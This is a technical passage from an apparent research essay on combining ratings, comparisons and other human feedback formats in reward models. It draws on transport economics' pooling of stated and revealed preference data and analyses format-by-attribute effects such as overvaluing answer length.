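Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice for chatbots, had no general advantage.

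To combine all six kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues averaged the scores of the six reward models, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to models whose predictions were less uncertain. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind.

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural unit, so a model whose scores vary more has more influence on the average unless researchers standardise the scores first. Weighting by uncertainty would not help with a format effect that all raters share, because a model can learn such an effect with great certainty.

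### One reward and four likelihoods

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, learn a single reward from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops. Each kind has its own likelihood, a formula for how probable a judgment is given the reward. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with a scale parameter. For ratings, the formula is

P(rating = k) = σ(ψₖ − R) − σ(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where R is the total reward of the behaviour and the ψs are cutpoints between neighbouring ratings. If the cutpoints for a rating of 3 are 0 and 1, a behaviour with R = .5 gets a 3 about 24 percent of the time. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from 4 to 5 can take a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4. Stops become more likely as the robot's mistakes add up. A neural network estimates the reward of each action and how uncertain that estimate is, and training looks for rewards that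 make all the feedback probable at once.

According to Baur and colleagues, using a separate term for each format removes the need to decide by hand how much each kind of feedback should count. But the scale parameters still affect the weighting, because a larger β makes every comparison stronger evidence. In the main experiments, the model already had the β that had generated the comparisons, but with human raters a developer would have to estimate it.

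The tests used three grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a program trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, the average scores ranged from 93.5 to 100. Baur and colleagues also tried averaging separately trained reward models on four of the tasks, much as Metz and colleagues had done, and the scores ranged from 47.3 to 94.1.

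Comparisons and ratings together did better than either alone on four of the six tasks, but the combination also had more judgments to learn from. In an experiment in the appendix, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total number of judgments.

| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Comparisons and ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
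| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Pendulum | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| Pole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spacecraft | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 | 112.4 |

With equal numbers of judgments, mixing comparisons and ratings brought no clear gain on any task. Many of the scores for the grids and the spacecraft have standard errors of about ten points, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. Ratings and demonstrations complemented each other better. On the grid with a cliff, they scored 99.1 together, compared with 61.6 for ratings alone and 45.4 for demonstrations alone. A demonstration shows one good route in detail, while ratings also provide information about the rest of the grid. Ratings and comparisons of similar behaviour are more like two noisy measurements of the same thing.

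Baur and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong noise level in the model. They generated almost random comparisons but set β as if the comparisons were reliable. On the grid with a cliff, this lowered the score from 59.2 to 46.9 with comparisons alone, and from 100 to 90.3 with all four kinds of feedback. Poor demonstrations had a larger effect, lowering the score with all four kinds from 100 to 38.1.

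In both studies, the researchers simulated the feedback from the reward that the models had to recover. Metz and colleagues calculated ratings, comparisons and descriptions directly from it, and took demonstrations and corrections from programs trained on it. Baur and colleagues used the true reward for all four kinds of feedback in their study. A simulated rater could make mistakes, but it could not give speed more weight in ratings than in comparisons. The simulations therefore exclude format-by-attribute interactions and can't show how well either method would cope with them. Good results with noisy comparisons don't show this either, because a changed weight shifts answers systematically rather than at random.

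Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collected ratings from people for two robotic tasks. But their method learns from ratings alone, and its theory assumes that each person has one fixed reward and sorts behaviours by it without error.

### How transport economists pool two sources

Transport economists have been combining data on different kinds of choices since about 1990, when Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a method. Researchers can use surveys to ask about trains that don't exist yet, but people may not do what they say they would. Records of actual trips avoid this problem, but price and travel time are often correlated in them, which makes it hard to estimate how much each matters.

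For a choice between two ways to travel, A and B, the pooled model is

actual choices: P(A) = σ(w · (x_A − x_B))

stated choices: P(A) = σ(μ w · (x_A − x_B))

Here x lists the attributes, such as price and time, and w lists their weights, which are the same for both sources. The scale parameter μ is below 1 if survey answers are noisier than actual choices. Each source can also have its own terms, such as a general preference for rail that appears only in the survey.

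The scale parameter is necessary because a choice model's coefficients depend on noise as well as on people's tastes, as Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*. Suppose actual choices give coefficients of .9 for price and .6 for time, and a survey gives .6 and .4. Both survey coefficients are two-thirds as large, so the tastes are the same and the survey answers are noisier. If the survey gave .6 and .6, no value of μ could make the two sets match.

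A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the weights really are shared. The researcher fits a model to each source separately and a pooled model to both, and calculates

2(L₁ + L₂ − Lₚ)

where each L is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to its data. With six attributes and two sources, the separate models have 12 parameters and the pooled model has 7, namely six weights and one scale parameter. That leaves 5 degrees of freedom. If the weights are shared, the result exceeds 11.1 only 5 percent of the time in large samples. When the test fails for some attributes, the usual advice is to give those attributes separate weights and pool the rest, according to Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*.

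### An application that fails the test

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a route in Japan where people travel by train, bus or car. Their data were 255 actual choices and 434 stated ones, in which bus and car passengers said how they would travel if, for example, the trains were faster or more of them had high-grade carriages.

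| Data | Value of an hour saved on a business trip |
|---|---|
| Actual choices | about 1,500 yen |
| Stated choices | about 400 yen |
| Both, pooled | about 560 yen |

Morikawa and colleagues don't report a likelihood-ratio test, but one can be calculated from their results. The log-likelihoods are −149.25 for actual choices, −271.18 for stated choices and −427.59 for the pooled model, so the statistic is 14.3. The separate models have 13 parameters in total and the pooled model has 10, which gives 3 degrees of freedom. If the weights were shared, a value this high would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

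The true probability is probably higher, because the test treats answers as independent even though each bus or car passenger could answer for up to four scenarios. *Combining RP and SP data* raises the same objection to Hensher and Bradley's (1993) popular method of estimating the scale parameter, introduced in *Using stated response choice data to enrich revealed preference discrete choice models*.

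The pooled value of 560 yen is also much closer to the value estimated from stated choices than to the one from actual choices, probably in part because the survey supplied more choices.

The pooled model predicted that 73.5 percent of trips would be by rail, almost exactly the observed 73.6 percent. This match is poor evidence for the shared weights, because Morikawa and colleagues estimated the general preference for each way of travelling from the actual choices, which makes the predicted shares match the observed ones even if the weights are wrong. Similarly, a reward model can get the overall win rates of several chatbots right while giving response length the wrong weight.

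Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are right either. Helveston and colleagues simulated car purchases in which buyers cared about something missing from the data, such as a car's style. If style goes with a higher price, the purchases make people look less sensitive to price than they are. When survey answers were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, the test found no conflict. The test could also wrongly reject pooling when the purchases came from only a few sets of cars. The first problem is more worrying for preference data, because ratings and comparisons that overvalue length by the same amount will pass the test.

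Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001) asked different groups of people to rate options, rank them or choose one, and then converted the ratings into rankings and choices. The converted answers did not reliably lead to the same conclusions as rankings and choices that people made directly. People often gave tied ratings, a difficulty that also came up with chatbot answers.

### A reward model with format terms

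The likelihood-ratio test can show that weights differ, and a further term in the model can show where. For an answer with attributes x₁, x₂ and so on, let its score in channel c be

s_c(x) = r(x) + Σₖ dₖ,c xₖ

Here r is the shared reward, and dₖ,c is the extra weight that attribute k gets in that channel, the format-by-attribute interaction. For comparisons (C) and ratings (R), the likelihoods are then

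P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_C [s_C(A) − s_C(B)])

P(rating of k or lower) = σ(ψₖ − β_R s_R(x))

A developer can also give each rater her own cutpoints to correct for leniency, much like the severity terms in the Rasch models described earlier. If every d is 0, the model has one shared reward, plus a scale parameter for each channel.

Suppose raters give accuracy a weight of 1 in both formats and really value length at .2. They give length that weight when they compare answers but .6 when they rate answers one at a time, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough with nothing beside it. A model that pools both kinds of feedback equally and has no format terms learns a weight of .4 for length.

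Now let answer A be three units longer than answer B, and B one unit more accurate.

| Weight on length | A's advantage in length | B's advantage in accuracy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2, in comparisons | .6 | 1 | B |
| .4, pooled | 1.2 | 1 | A |
| .6, in ratings | 1.8 | 1 | A |

The pooled model picks A, although the raters value B more.

Separate scale parameters don't solve this and can make it worse. When answers are close in score, a judgment's influence on the estimated weights grows roughly with the square of β. If β were twice as large for ratings as for comparisons, the pooled weight would be about (4 × .6 + .2)/5 = .52. A large β means that judgments are consistent, and raters who all overvalue length in the same way are consistent, so β wouldn't reduce their influence.

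With format terms, the model can fit both channels, but it doesn't have a unique solution. From the data, the shared weight plus each format's extra weight is .6 for ratings and .2 for comparisons, which gives two equations with three unknowns.

| Shared weight on length | Extra weight in ratings | Extra weight in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| .2 | .4 | 0 |
| .4 | .2 | −.2 |
| .6 | 0 | −.4 |

All three rows predict exactly the same judgments. The model recovers the gap of .4 between the channels, but not which channel is right.

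Software will usually return an answer anyway. Developers often keep extra terms small by penalising the sum of their squares, which is smallest in the middle row. The developer would then get the pooled weight of .4 again, but from a model that seems to have corrected for the format. If the penalty uses absolute values instead, their total is .4 for every shared weight between .2 and .6, so the penalty doesn't narrow the choice within that range.

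Even the gap depends on an assumption, because each format has its own scale. Suppose the estimated coefficients are .6 for length and 1 for accuracy in ratings, and .2 and 1 in comparisons. If the format doesn't affect the weight on accuracy, the two scales are equal and the gap is .4, in the weight on length. But if the format doesn't affect the weight on length, the scale for comparisons must be a third of the scale for ratings. Accuracy then has a weight of 3 in comparisons and 1 in ratings, a gap of 2.

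More attributes make one explanation more plausible. If four other attributes have equal coefficients in both channels, it is simpler to suppose that the format changed the weight on length than that it changed the other five weights. With six attributes and two channels, the model can estimate at most five gaps, which is also the number of degrees of freedom in the test. A model with all five gaps has 12 parameters and fits exactly as well as two separate models, so the gain comes from leaving most gaps at zero.

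### Deciding which channel is right

The easiest solution is to choose a reference format and set its extra weights to zero, as Eid's model does for questionnaires. Morikawa and colleagues did something similar when they used only the actual-choice model for predictions, because they wanted to know what people would do. Economists have usually presumed that actual choices are more reliable, as *Combining Revealed Preference Data with Stated Preference Data* notes. Ratings and comparisons are both answers to a researcher's question, so neither has that advantage.

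A developer might choose ratings because users normally see one answer at a time. But comparisons might reflect users' values better if users, like the people who saw only one CD player, can't judge an attribute without something to compare it with.

Adding more formats does not remove the ambiguity by itself, because each new format adds one equation and one unknown. To resolve it, researchers would have to assume that format effects are unrelated and average to zero. Even then, if such effects on the weight of length have a standard deviation of .2, it would take 16 formats to estimate the shared weight with a standard error of .05. The assumption is also doubtful, because rankings, choices and graded comparisons all show answers side by side. These three formats could outweigh ratings in the pooled estimate without providing three independent measurements. A format that differs more from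 both ratings and side-by-side comparisons, such as having people edit an answer until they are satisfied, would be more informative.

An outside criterion can support one channel over the other. For example, a developer could make some answers longer without adding information and others more accurate, show them to users at random, and measure how often users solve their problems. If a unit of accuracy raised the success rate by ten percentage points and a unit of length raised it by two, this would support the weight of .2. If a unit of length raised it by six points, this would support the ratings instead. But people may also want an answer to be pleasant to read or respectful, and the success rate would not measure that.

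Changing the attributes separately matters because good overall results don't show that the weights are right. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the trained program performed. In the Humanoid environment, programs trained on rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward still came close to expert performance.

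Another approach builds on Ghosal and colleagues' calibration method. Researchers could tell raters to treat accuracy as five times as important as length, and then have them both rate and compare answers. If the comparisons showed the instructed weight of .2 on length and the ratings showed .6, the format effect would be in the ratings. This would require estimating the extra weights, whereas Ghosal and colleagues estimated only β. It also assumes that a format distorts judgments the same way whether raters follow instructions or their own values, but someone who follows a rule carefully may not make the mistakes she makes when judging freely.

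### The data such a model needs

The same people have to judge the same answers in both formats, with some repeats in each. Half of the raters should start with each format, with enough time between formats to make it hard to remember their earlier judgments.

The repeated ratings show whether the weights change even when the format stays the same. If the weight on length falls from 0.6 to 0.4 the second time people rate the same answers in the same format, practice or tiredness may explain part of the gap between formats.

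The answers have to differ on several attributes, which shouldn't be too closely correlated. Transport economists design their surveys so that price and time vary independently. Longer chatbot answers are often more detailed, so researchers may have to write or edit some answers to separate length from detail. They also need good measures of the attributes. The density of numbers and capitalised words would be a poor measure of accuracy, because it hardly predicted perceived factuality in PRISM.

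The number of judgments doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose each channel provides choices between answers that are close in score, β is 1, and length is measured in standard deviations of the difference in length between two answers. If length is unrelated to the other attributes, about 400 independent choices per channel would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of .4. If length correlates at .8 with accuracy, the number rises to about 1,100. A real study would need more, because repeated judgments by the same raters count for less than independent ones. Estimating a separate gap for each rater would take far more data than the six conversations a typical PRISM participant provided.

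Neither the reward models described so far nor the earlier methods that Baur and colleagues review have a format-by-attribute term. It seems that nobody has published a reward model with one. The closest precedent comes from marketing, where Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000) collected choices and ratings of yoghurt from the same people in the Netherlands. They used a logit model for the choices and an ordered model for the ratings, and linked the two by estimating how tastes varied from person to person.
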